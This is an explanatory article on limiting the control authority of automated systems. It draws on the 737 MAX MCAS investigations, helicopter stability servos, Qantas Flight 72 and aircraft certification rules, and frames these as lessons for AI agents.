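# Limiting what automated systems may command: the 737 MAX investigations and their lessons for AI agents

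## What is control authority, and what was MCAS for?

Control authority is the full extent of what an automatic system can command the thing it controls to do. Anything that acts without waiting for a person has some, including autopilots, thermostats, warehouse robots and AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, accounts or machines as well as producing text. Engineers contain control authority with limits, each a stated and enforced restriction on one part of it. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is an unusually well-documented case of a function with too much control authority. MCAS was software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down, and it played a part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

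Lane-keeping assistance turns a car's steering wheel when the car drifts towards a painted line. Its power over the car depends partly on the size of each correction, perhaps two degrees of wheel, and on how fast and how long the wheel turns. It also depends on whether corrections can follow one another immediately. Ten corrections of two degrees add up to twenty degrees if nothing reverses them, and that cumulative effect can put the car in the next lane. The conditions under which the system acts matter too, because a system that relies on one camera will steer away from a line that isn't there whenever the camera mistakes a shadow for one. Finally, the system's priority over the driver determines whether a firm grip on the wheel stops the correction or the driver has to find an off switch. A designer can limit one of these strictly and leave another unlimited.

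### How the tail holds the nose level

An airliner flies level when the forces tipping its nose up and down cancel out, and much of that balancing happens at the tail. The horizontal stabilizer is the large, wing-like surface there, and on the 737 the whole surface pivots. When its front edge rises, the tail gains lift and swings up, so the nose goes down. The pilot uses the control column to move the elevator, a smaller flap along the stabilizer's rear edge. Pulling the column back raises the elevator, which pushes the tail down and the nose up.

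Pilots trim an aircraft by moving the stabilizer to the position where the aircraft stays level with no pull or push on the column. Without trim, they might have to hold the column against a steady force for hours, which would be exhausting. On the 737, they trim with electric thumb switches or by turning a large wheel between the two seats by hand. A mistrim is a wrong stabilizer position, which the pilot must counteract with the elevator.

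Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It depends on the aircraft's motion as well as where the nose points, so an aircraft sinking with its nose level can still have a large angle of attack. Lift increases with angle of attack until the air stops following the wing's upper surface. Lift then drops, which is called a stall. On the 737, a small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle.

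A large mistrim is dangerous because the stabilizer and the elevator push on the same tail, and the stabilizer is stronger. Roughly, suppose each degree of stabilizer mistrim pushes the nose down by an amount *a*, and each degree of elevator pushes it up by a smaller amount *b*. If the elevator can travel at most *E* degrees, the pilot can hold the nose level only while the mistrim is less than *bE/a*. Beyond that, the nose drops even with the column all the way back. Control becomes difficult well before that limit, because elevator travel used to hold the nose level is not available for climbing or turning. In the summary of its review of the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2020), concluded that repeated MCAS commands had produced a mistrim that crews could not counter with the elevator alone.

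The crew can still correct the mistrim with the thumb switches, or with the hand wheel if the electric system is off. But the wheel gets harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review was conducted by a panel of experts from nine countries and the European Union, who examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls.

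### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger, more powerful engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings generate lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which helps push the nose up. The pilot then needs less pull on the column to raise the nose further. According to the FAA, this made the column feel lighter than the regulations allow in a small range of flight conditions, such as the approach to a stall and hard manoeuvring.

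US rules require the force needed to pull back the control column to increase as angle of attack increases. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the final rule that ordered the redesign of MCAS, cites three regulations that require this. The increasing force helps the pilot feel that the aircraft is approaching a stall. If the column gets lighter instead, the pilot is more likely to keep pulling.

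A manufacturer can choose how to meet such a rule, provided it shows compliance. Boeing, which had designed the MAX to handle and feel like the NG, chose software. Both aircraft already had a speed trim system, which automatically moves the stabilizer in manual flight when the speed changes, and Boeing added MCAS to that system as a new function. When the angle of attack passes a threshold, MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down. The pilot then has to pull harder to keep the nose where it is, so the column feels heavier, as the rules require. When the angle falls again, MCAS moves the stabilizer back.

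The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the column felt rather than to trim the aircraft, and that the regulations had never accounted for such a use. The panel believed that properly examining this new use would probably have revealed the stabilizer's potential to overpower the elevator. MCAS used the most powerful pitch control on the aircraft just to make pilots pull a few pounds harder in flight conditions that airline crews hardly ever enter.

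The panel found that Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, in particular the wind-up turn, a test in which the pilot steadily tightens a banked turn. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near the stall was unacceptable with the older speed trim function alone. A stabilizer must move further at low speed to have the same effect, and the largest single MCAS command grew from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during this change.

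The FAA's later accounts show how each part of control authority described above applied to MCAS as the agency first certified it.

| Part of control authority | MCAS as first certified |
|---|---|
| Size of one command | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at low speed, less at high speed |
| Rate | 0.27 degrees per second |
| Duration | A little over nine seconds for the largest command |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches, for as long as the sensed angle of attack stayed high |
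| Cumulative effect | No limit within MCAS: each command added its full movement, wherever the stabilizer already stood |
| Conditions for acting | Autopilot off, flaps retracted, and one sensor reporting an angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed |
| Priority over the human | The thumb switches overrode it and two cutout switches disabled it, but pulling on the column did not stop it |

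The damage came from repeated commands whose effects accumulated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false reading persists, each command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down, and the pilot trims back one degree each time and then releases the switch. The mistrim is 1.5 degrees after the first round, 3 after the second and 4.5 after the third. A pilot who trimmed all the way back every time would stay at zero. One who made only short corrections would lose ground each round, and releasing the switch would start the timer for the next command. The limit on the size of a single command was never exceeded, but it gave no protection because nothing limited the total effect of many commands. The redesigned software has such a limit.

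Pilots of earlier 737s could interrupt an automatic nose-down stabilizer movement by pulling the column back. The MAX suspends that feature while MCAS is making a command because, the FAA explains, a pilot at high angle of attack is nearly always pulling back, which would have stopped MCAS whenever it was needed. This reasoning is sound if the angle-of-attack reading is correct, but when the reading was false, pilots could not stop MCAS by pulling back, which is the most natural response to a dive.

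### Was it an anti-stall system?

Press reports commonly called MCAS "anti-stall software", and so did Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers. The label is understandable because MCAS pushes the nose down at high angles of attack, as a pilot does to recover from a stall.

In the FAA's account, MCAS instead improves the feel of the controls outside normal flight, and the aircraft can fly on and land safely without it. Without MCAS, a pilot at a high angle of attack would feel a lighter column but could still push it forward to lower the nose. The FAA also reported that, in extensive tests with Boeing, the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules both with and without MCAS and the speed trim system. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, similarly concludes from the agency's own flight tests that MCAS plays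 a limited part in stability and stall behaviour. It finds that the aircraft needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules but remains stable if MCAS fails.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, had said it could not completely rule out that MCAS and the related functions were working as a stall protection system. When Boeing's test pilots stalled the aircraft with flaps and landing gear up, its nose dropped. Under the rules, a natural nose drop is one of the signs by which a pilot can recognise a stall, but this drop seemed to the panel to come from the automation, probably from MCAS moving the stabilizer. The panel recommended that the FAA examine how the aircraft stalls without these functions.

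The FAA's tests with and without MCAS come closest to an answer. Because the FAA was judging an aircraft it had certified, the European flight tests that point the same way deserve weight. "Anti-stall" is a poor name for a function that Boeing conceived to make the control column heavier in fast turns. The name fits the low-speed extension better, because Boeing added that to address the aircraft's behaviour near the stall.

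FAA rules allow a single failure to disable a function if the aircraft can fly and land safely without it, and the agency considers MCAS such a function. It says a 737 MAX in normal flight should never reach an angle of attack high enough to trigger MCAS. A failure that leaves MCAS inactive therefore poses little danger. Almost all the danger came from MCAS activating when it should not, and the severity depended on its control authority.

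### The two accidents and the people who investigated them

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, flying from Jakarta to Pangkal Pinang, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, flying from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, crashed, killing all 157 on board. The flights lasted 13 minutes and six minutes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In each case, a single sensor sent a falsely high angle of attack, the flight control computer accepted it as valid, and MCAS pushed the nose down. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left and right readings were 21 degrees apart, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated the left sensor wrongly. The crew on that aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault, used the cutout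 switches and landed safely. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash and published its final report in October 2019. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau did not publish its own final report until December 2022, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) soon criticised it, as Hamilton (2022) reported in *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX*. The NTSB took part in both foreign investigations because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States, and it also examined the US certification process. In September 2019 it warned that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as Boeing's safety analysis assumed.

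The Joint Authorities Technical Review, led by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart, studied the original certification but had no say in whether the aircraft should fly again. A separate group of safety, systems and flight-test specialists reviewed the redesign, and the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes their task. The FAA's own engineers and pilots spent more than 60,000 hours on the changes, and EASA independently reviewed the whole flight control system. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight.

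## In what ways can engineers limit what automation may command?

MCAS limited the size of each command but not the total. Engineers can use several other kinds of limit, some mechanical and some in software, and each leaves part of the automation's control authority unrestricted. They usually combine several and judge the combination by working out what would happen if the automation gave the worst command it could.

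### Stops, short actuators and rate limits

A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that blocks further movement. In *Integrated Stability and Control Augmentation System*, a patent for a helicopter control system, end stops halt the piston that moves the controls. No false reading or programming error can shift a stop. But it allows the same movement at every airspeed, even though a control surface has much more effect at high airspeed. And a stop on a surface that the pilot also moves must allow every movement the pilot may need, so it hardly restrains the automation.

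One way around this is to give the automation its own actuator (the device that turns a command into movement) that can move only a short distance. Helicopter stability systems are the classic example. A helicopter tends to drift from the attitude, or tilt, that the pilot has set, and the stability system makes small, quick corrections through an actuator called a series servo. The servo sits between the pilot's stick and the rotor, and adds its movement to the pilot's without moving the stick.

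The actuator's travel is usually about 10 percent of the pilot's control travel in either direction, according to *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response* (Key and Heffley, 2002), a study for NASA and the US Army. The figure is based on a hardover, a fault in which the actuator runs to one end of its travel and stays there. The pilot then has 90 percent of the control left to counteract the 10 percent. Some designs divide the actuator travel between systems. *Helicopter Automatic Flight Control System Panel*, from a US Navy training manual, describes two stability systems with 5 percent each, so a fault in one can affect only half the total.

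A series servo must be fast to damp quick disturbances. Key and Heffley give a speed of about 100 percent of control travel per second, at which a hardover takes a tenth of a second. No pilot can react that quickly, so only the servo's limited travel protects the aircraft.

A rate limit restricts how fast automation can move the controls, rather than how far. The same helicopters have a trim servo that can move the controls through their whole range, but only at about 10 percent of full travel per second. If it runs away, the pilot has a few seconds to stop it, and a good chance of noticing because this servo also moves the stick. The limit doesn't help if the pilot isn't paying attention, because a slow movement that nobody stops eventually goes as far as a fast one.

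### Time limits, re-arming and the total

The basic calculation needs three quantities. Let *C* be the limit on the size of one command, *r* the rate of movement, and *t* the time until a person or a monitor intervenes. One fault then moves the surface by

*d* = the smaller of *C* and *r × t*.

The size limit, *C*, determines the outcome for the series servo because *r × t* passes it almost at once. For the trim servo, *C* is the whole range, so the outcome depends on *t*.

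A time limit ends a command after a set period. It suits a system that cannot measure the position of the control surface, but it limits the surface's movement only indirectly. If the motor runs faster than the designer assumed, the surface moves further before the time runs out. The larger weakness is that the timer can start again, so the movement from repeated commands can add up. Designers therefore need a re-arming rule, which sets what must happen before the automation may act again. The rule may require a waiting period, a return of the sensor reading to normal, or a reset by the crew. A waiting period only slows the build-up of movement. Requiring a normal reading prevents repeated commands when a sensor is stuck at a false value, but an intermittent fault allows another command each time the reading returns to normal. A crew reset is stricter, but the function is unavailable until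 someone has time to restore it.

A hypothetical trim function moves a stabilizer at 0.3 degrees per second, stops after 1 degree, and re-arms five seconds after each movement ends. If a sensor sticks at a false value and nobody trims back, the first command reaches its limit in 3.3 seconds. Three commands, with the two waiting periods between them, take 20 seconds and move the stabilizer 3 degrees. After a minute it has moved 7.5 degrees, unless it has already hit its mechanical stop.

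Adding a cumulative limit of 1 degree, measured from the stabilizer's position before the first command, leaves no travel for the second and third commands, so they do not move the stabilizer. The table also includes a pilot who stops each movement after two seconds but does not reverse it.

| What happens | Total without a cumulative limit | Total with a cumulative limit of 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
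| One activation, no intervention | 1.0 degree | 1.0 degree |
| One activation, halted after 2 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| Three activations, no intervention | 3.0 degrees | 1.0 degree |
| Three activations, each halted after 2 seconds | 1.8 degrees | 1.0 degree |

In general, *n* identical activations move the surface by *n × d*, or by the cumulative limit if that is smaller. Without a cumulative limit, even the alert pilot in the last row ends up worse off than an inattentive pilot with one.

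The limit then depends on how the software sets the reference position. If it takes a new reference each time it re-arms, every activation can add another degree, and the total is 3 degrees again. But the reference can't stay fixed for a whole flight, because the correct trim changes as the aircraft burns fuel and changes speed. The designer has to decide which events may move the reference, and any of those events allows travel beyond the original limit if it happens at the wrong moment. A series servo avoids this problem because its travel is measured from the centre of its own range, so twenty commands in the same direction can move it no further than one large one.

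### How large should the limit be?

The automation needs enough travel to do its job, but not so much that the remaining controls can't overcome it. Honeywell's *Development and Flight Test of an Advanced Hydrofluidic Stabilization System* (1976), written for the US Army, describes how this limit was chosen for the series servos of a UH-1 helicopter.

The engineers began by listing everything that would use up travel. In roll, a turn needed 0.75 degrees of movement at the swash plate, the tilting plate that passes control movements to the rotor blades. A sideways gust of 20 feet per second needed 0.80 degrees, and switching the system on needed 0.10. These demands are brief and seldom peak together, so adding them directly would overstate the need. The engineers took the square root of the sum of their squares instead:

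√(0.75² + 0.80² + 0.10²) ≈ 1.10 degrees.

They added 0.24 degrees to this for the components' manufacturing tolerances, which are always present. The total was 1.34 degrees out of the 10 available in each direction, or 13.4 percent. The same method gave 13.8 percent for pitch and 11.2 percent for the tail rotor.

They then simulated hardovers. One second after the failure, a hovering helicopter was rolling at 18 degrees per second with 15 percent travel and at 30 degrees per second with 25 percent. At 80 knots the rates were 13.5 and 22.5. In both conditions, the roll rate grew in proportion to the travel.

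They also had to know what happens when a healthy servo runs out of travel. With the limit set at 10 percent, only fairly large disturbances used up all the travel. The helicopter then responded much as it would have with no stability system, though less sharply, and Honeywell saw no serious loss of performance. This may not hold for other aircraft. Key and Heffley warn that if a helicopter is unstable without its stability system, the pilot may find the sudden change unpredictable and struggle to adapt.

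Honeywell recommended servo travel of at least 15 percent. It then fitted servos with 18.2 percent in pitch, 25 percent in roll and 19.3 percent in yaw, because they were available from an earlier programme. The travel in roll was nearly twice the calculated need, and it made the simulated hardover two-thirds faster than it would have been at 15 percent. The system flew satisfactorily, but the range calculation did not require the extra travel.

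When an automated function moves an airliner's stabilizer, the pilot's remaining control is mainly the elevator. As in the previous section, the mistrim has to stay below *bE/a*, with elevator travel to spare for manoeuvring. The total displacement from all the function's commands has to meet this limit. Suppose the pilot of the invented aircraft can hold the nose level against 1.5 degrees of mistrim. A single 1-degree command stays within that limit, but a second takes the stabilizer past it ten seconds after the fault began. A designer who had checked only one activation would have approved the function.

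### When the job needs more travel than is safe

Sometimes no size meets both requirements, as in a case Key and Heffley worked on. A pilot wearing night-vision goggles on a moonless night can't see the fine texture that reveals a slow drift, so hovering becomes hard work. The Army's handling standard addresses this with a control system that holds the helicopter at the attitude set by the stick's position. Doing this fully requires a series servo with almost as much travel as the pilot has, which would defeat the purpose of the 10 percent limit.

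The easiest way to make do with limited authority is to reduce what the function has to do. Honeywell restricted its heading and altitude modes to speeds above about 50 knots and had the pilot trim the aircraft before engaging them, so the short-travel servos were sufficient.

Engineers can also split the job between a fast actuator with little travel and a slow one with a lot. In the EH101 helicopter, as Fenton, Rawnsley and colleagues describe it, fast series actuators suppress disturbances while slow actuators with full travel re-trim the aircraft. Key and Heffley tried a version of this on a simulated UH-60. The series servo alone damped rotation. The series and trim servos shared the task of holding attitude, and the system faded out the series servo's share as that servo ran short of travel. The fade took five seconds because fades of one to three seconds had proved too abrupt in earlier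 flight tests.

Pilots rated the aircraft better with modest use of the trim servo, especially around the hover, and its response stayed predictable in moderately aggressive manoeuvres. But the trial didn't test the design quite as intended, because through an oversight the fade began when the series servo reached 100 percent of its range instead of 80.

Splitting control between a fast and a slow servo weakens the cumulative limit. *Combined series and parallel servo control for aircraft*, a patent, explains that the slow servo shifts the trim position so that the fast one can return to its centre and regain its full travel. Because the reference position moves, the two servos together can gradually take the controls through their whole range, and the 10 percent limit restricts only what they can do quickly. The remaining protection is the rate limit and a pilot who notices the stick moving.

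A designer can also leave the large, slow corrections to a person. *Semi-automatic flight control system utilizing limited authority stabilization system* (Griffith, Miller and Tribken, 1978) proposed an indicator that shows when the automation's short-travel actuator is near its limit, so the pilot can re-trim by hand. This keeps the automation limited to short travel, but the aircraft depends on the pilot watching the indicator.

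If none of this is enough, engineers can either abandon the function or let the automation move the controls through their full range and make its commands trustworthy by other means. The Army's Comanche helicopter used the second approach with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into commands to the actuators. Airbus airliners have worked this way since the A320 of 1988. Safety in these designs depends heavily on software limits, redundant computers and checks of the incoming data.

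### Qantas Flight 72

Flight-envelope protection is automation that keeps an aircraft away from speeds and attitudes at which it would stall or suffer damage, even if the pilot's inputs would take it there. On 7 October 2008, the protections of a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth twice pushed the nose down when there was no need to. After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), which shows how several kinds of limit behaved in the same accident.

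Two functions could respond to a high angle of attack, and both had limits that varied with flight conditions. High angle-of-attack protection lowers the nose to prevent a stall. Its maximum depended on several factors and was about 4 degrees of elevator at the time. Below 500 feet, it acted only after the reading had stayed high for two seconds. Anti pitch-up compensation counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. It could add as much as 6 degrees, but only above Mach 0.65 with the landing gear and flaps retracted.

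Limits that vary with speed or height match control authority to the need far better than a fixed stop can, but a false speed or height can select the wrong limit. For most data, the A330 guards against this by taking the middle value of three independent sources, so one bad source can't decide the result.

Angle of attack was an exception. Two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slips sideways they can both be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor on the left. Airbus therefore had the flight control computers average sensor 1, on the left, with sensor 2, on the right, and use all three to check for errors. The check worked as follows:

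- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor's value stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that source for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor and without the usual rate limit on changes.

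This handled stuck values, steady drifts and single spikes. It failed when one false spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began.

On Flight 72, one of the three units that process air data began sending brief false values without marking them as invalid. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but a spike of 50.6 degrees arrived at the wrong moment and the computers averaged the two. Two protection functions responded to the resulting angle of 26 degrees by commanding a total of 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, 4 from one and 6 from the other.

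The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the computers gave a second command of up to 6 degrees, and the flight recorder captured 5.4 degrees of it.

The computers also applied a range check, but they applied it to the averaged angle of attack, where a good reading diluted the bad one. An average above 30 degrees would have switched off the high angle-of-attack protection and left only the 6-degree command, so a spike of 58 degrees would have caused a gentler dive than one of 50.6 degrees. The ATSB lists range checks on the separate inputs, and a comparison between angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch, among the features that, in hindsight, could have prevented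 or reduced the problem.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and about 2.8 seconds in the second. Envelope protection has to take priority over the pilot to prevent a pilot's mistake, much as MCAS had to ignore a pull on the column, but this also means the pilot cannot override the automation while it is wrong. The A330's protections held priority only briefly because the false value soon decayed.

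A cutoff is little use to people who don't know which system is at fault. This crew could have prevented the first dive by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit in the two minutes before it. But they got no message to do so amid a stream of spurious warnings, and the ATSB found it unreasonable to expect them to work it out. When the same fault struck another Qantas A330 that December, the crew had a new procedure from Airbus. They switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and no dive followed.

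The ATSB concluded that the accident required both the software weakness and the rare fault in the air data unit, and that neither manufacturer had foreseen the problem in its own equipment. Airbus had introduced the weakness while fixing a different problem found in flight testing. Its safety assessment had recognized that a falsely high angle of attack could cause a dangerous dive, but had not identified this way it could happen. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects an oscillating source for the rest of the flight. The ATSB advised designers of new systems to test a range of input values in every mode of operation, especially during changes between modes.

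The investigators also considered whether the weakness could have destroyed an aircraft, and thought it very unlikely, mostly because of limits on control authority. The 10-degree command was close to the maximum the two functions could produce together. After two dives, the computers' fault detection could be expected to switch the system to a mode with fewer protections, which limited how often the dives could repeat. Near the ground, one function was unavailable and the other was slow to act. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilot did nothing. On Flight 72, the input checks filtered out almost all the false spikes. A few got through and people were injured, but the limits on size, repetition and flight conditions prevented a worse outcome.

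Input checks also cannot catch an error that arises inside the computer after the data have passed them. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, says this probably happened as control switched between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. The NTSB (2025) recorded that Airbus, in a preliminary assessment, identified the software design of those computers as a possible factor. Airbus also said that intense solar radiation might have caused the malfunction, as FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported, and the FAA ordered emergency modifications to about 545 aircraft. If the radiation explanation is right, a computer can turn correct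 sensor data into a false command, and only limits that act after the computer can still help.

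## How do regulators certify that such a limit is safe?

The manufacturer proposes a limit on how many degrees an automatic function may move a stabilizer, since US and European rules do not set one. It then works out what would happen if the function wrongly moved the stabilizer by the full amount, and must show the regulator that such an event is mild enough or rare enough to accept. Boeing applied in June 2012 to add the 737 MAX to the existing 737 type certificate, the document by which a regulator approves a design. The FAA approved the first version in March 2017.

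### From the first hazard list to the test flights

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and ranks each failure by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes this step and those that follow. The FAA issued this guidance after approving the MAX, but the guidance draws on industry standards, including one Boeing had chosen to meet on that aircraft.

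An automatic trim function can fail to move the stabilizer when needed, or move it when it shouldn't. Control authority matters mostly in the second case, as it did with MCAS. The assessment therefore needs to give the size and rate of the largest command, whether commands can repeat, and what the engineers expect the crew to do, because "uncommanded nose-down trim" alone could describe anything from a nuisance to a crash.

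Engineers should rank the hazards before they settle the design, because the ranking determines what the design needs. In a preliminary system safety assessment, they check a proposed design against the rankings and turn the results into requirements. For a trim function, these might be a limit of 1 degree from the pilot's last trim position, and a way of enforcing that limit that keeps working despite the fault that caused a false command. The ranking also sets how rigorously the company must develop and check the software, since nobody can test every state of a complex system. If engineers underestimate the function's authority, they may require too few sensors and too little checking of the code.

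In the system safety assessment, engineers check whether the finished design meets its safety targets. They work out what would happen if each component failed, and which combinations of failures could cause each bad outcome. They must base this analysis on the authority the system has in the software that will actually fly. The manufacturer then considers the systems together, because several modest failures can add up to a severe one.

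The FAA's list of what a typical analysis contains covers the system's functions and interfaces, its parts, each failure with its severity and probability, and the reasoning behind those figures, including any action required of the crew. It has no separate entry for control authority, so a reviewer has to find that information within the other material. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification documents for MCAS would not have made FAA technical staff aware of the limits on its authority.

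Boeing's hazard assessment and preliminary safety assessment also reached the FAA only when the agency was about to authorise official test flights. The panel judged this much too late to influence the design. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

Flight and simulator tests check whether the engineers ranked the severity of failures correctly. A test pilot flies the aircraft, someone introduces a fault, and the pilot waits a set time before recovering. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition of the guidance in force for the MAX, did not require tests of failures that the manufacturer already treated as catastrophic. This is sensible because such failures are dangerous to fly, but it makes tests most useful for failures that the manufacturer ranked lower, and may have ranked too low.

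A test cannot reveal a problem that its equipment does not reproduce. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the hand trim wheel, so a pilot correcting a large mistrim in the simulator could not discover how hard the real wheel would be to turn.

### Severity classes and probability targets

The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it must be. The table lists the failure classes in the FAA's 2024 guidance, with the highest acceptable probability of each failure per flight hour.

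| Class | What the failure does | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds slightly to the crew's work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduces margins or adds significantly to the crew's work, and may injure people | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces margins, overloads the crew so that they can't be relied on, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
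| Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. A failure at the major limit would happen about 750 times, or slightly less than once per aircraft. A failure at the hazardous limit would happen seven or eight times across the whole fleet. At the catastrophic limit, the expected number of failures is 0.075, so one would most likely never happen.

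The targets are approximate because failure rates are approximate. The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to twice the target for a major failure and up to three times the target for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It also warns that meeting the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

When Boeing was certifying the MAX, the US and European rules on equipment and systems differed. The US rule, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". Other failures that reduced the aircraft's capability, or the crew's ability to cope, had to be "improbable". The European rule set a separate probability level for each of three classes of failure: major, hazardous and catastrophic. It also stated explicitly that a catastrophic failure must not result from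 a single failure.

The FAA's 1988 guidance put every failure between minor and catastrophic into a single major class, with no separate hazardous class. The major class covered probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The guidance said that the more severe failures in this class should be rarer, and told manufacturers to agree on an acceptable probability for each with the FAA. European reviewers had a fixed target for failures that left the crew overwhelmed. Boeing needed both American and European approval, and its assessment of MCAS used the hazardous class with the 1-in-10-million target.

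The practical difference was smaller for single failures. Under the 1988 guidance, designers were to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that the aircraft would survive it. A long service record without the failure did not justify an exception, because such experience "can never be enough". But the guidance was not binding, and a manufacturer could propose another way to comply. The FAA added the single-failure requirement to section 25.1309 itself in 2024, though a separate US rule had already applied it to flight controls for decades.

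### The rules that restrict authority

Section 25.671, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires an aircraft to be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any single failure in its flight controls, including the trim system, other than a jam, "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". A separate provision covers jams and any control that runs away to a harmful position and sticks there. The reference to strength limits authority indirectly, because a large enough mistrim makes the column too heavy for an ordinary pilot to hold.

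Section 25.672 applies when an aircraft needs stability augmentation, or another automatic system, to meet the handling rules. It therefore covered MCAS, whose purpose was to give the column the required feel. The section has three parts:

- The pilot must get a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if it went unnoticed.
- The pilot must be able to counter the failure initially, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal direction.
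- After any single failure, the aircraft must remain safely controllable at whatever approved speed and altitude make that failure worst, and its trim, stability and stall behaviour must still allow a safe landing.

The last part is the closest the US rules come to a direct limit on an automatic function's authority. If one false sensor reading can trigger a function, the worst movement that function can cause must leave the aircraft controllable. The text doesn't mention repeated commands, but a stuck sensor that triggers twenty of them is still one failure, so on a natural reading the requirement covers their cumulative effect.

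The part about countering a failure is weaker. Switching off a trim function stops it from moving the stabilizer further but leaves the stabilizer where it is. A design could therefore meet the requirement for initial counteraction and still leave the crew with a mistrim that takes a long time to correct.

Section 25.675 requires stops that limit the travel of every movable control surface. The stops must withstand the loads on them, and wear must not shift the range of travel enough to harm the aircraft's handling. Because a stabilizer's stops have to allow every position the pilot needs, this rule hardly restricts the automation.

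Section 25.255 concerns flight with the trim in the wrong position. For the MAX, the Joint Authorities Technical Review reports, the test condition was a stabilizer 0.6 degrees too far nose-down. This figure had nothing to do with MCAS's original limit of the same size. It came from three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, the speed of the pilots' electric trim with flaps retracted:

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 degrees.

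The rule deals with jet upsets, in which an airliner suddenly departs from its intended flight path, and it prescribes three seconds of stabilizer movement. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so three seconds would have moved it 0.81 degrees, while a full low-speed command moved it 2.5 degrees. Passing at 0.6 degrees showed little about how the aircraft would handle after a full MCAS command. The panel also questioned whether three seconds suits automatic trim systems that depend on a pilot to notice a runaway and stop it.

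Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, including the autopilot. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so the rule mainly concerned other equipment. But the FAA's guidance on the rule is one source of the response times that engineers used to judge MCAS.

### Four seconds for the pilot

Test pilots know what is coming when they test a failure, so the FAA tells them to delay their response. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the usual delay is one second to recognise the fault and three more to react.

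The panel found that manufacturers had turned this test procedure into a design assumption, namely that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. For MCAS the calculation was

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

and a mistrim of just over 1 degree was not expected to give the pilot any trouble.

Raising the size limit made this assumption matter more, because the outcome of a single command came to depend on how quickly the pilot reacted. With a limit of 0.6 degrees, MCAS finishes its command in 2.2 seconds, before the assumed four seconds have passed, so a slow pilot faces the same first movement as a quick one. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, the command lasts 9.3 seconds. A pilot who intervenes after four seconds faces 1.08 degrees of mistrim, and one who takes ten seconds faces all 2.5.

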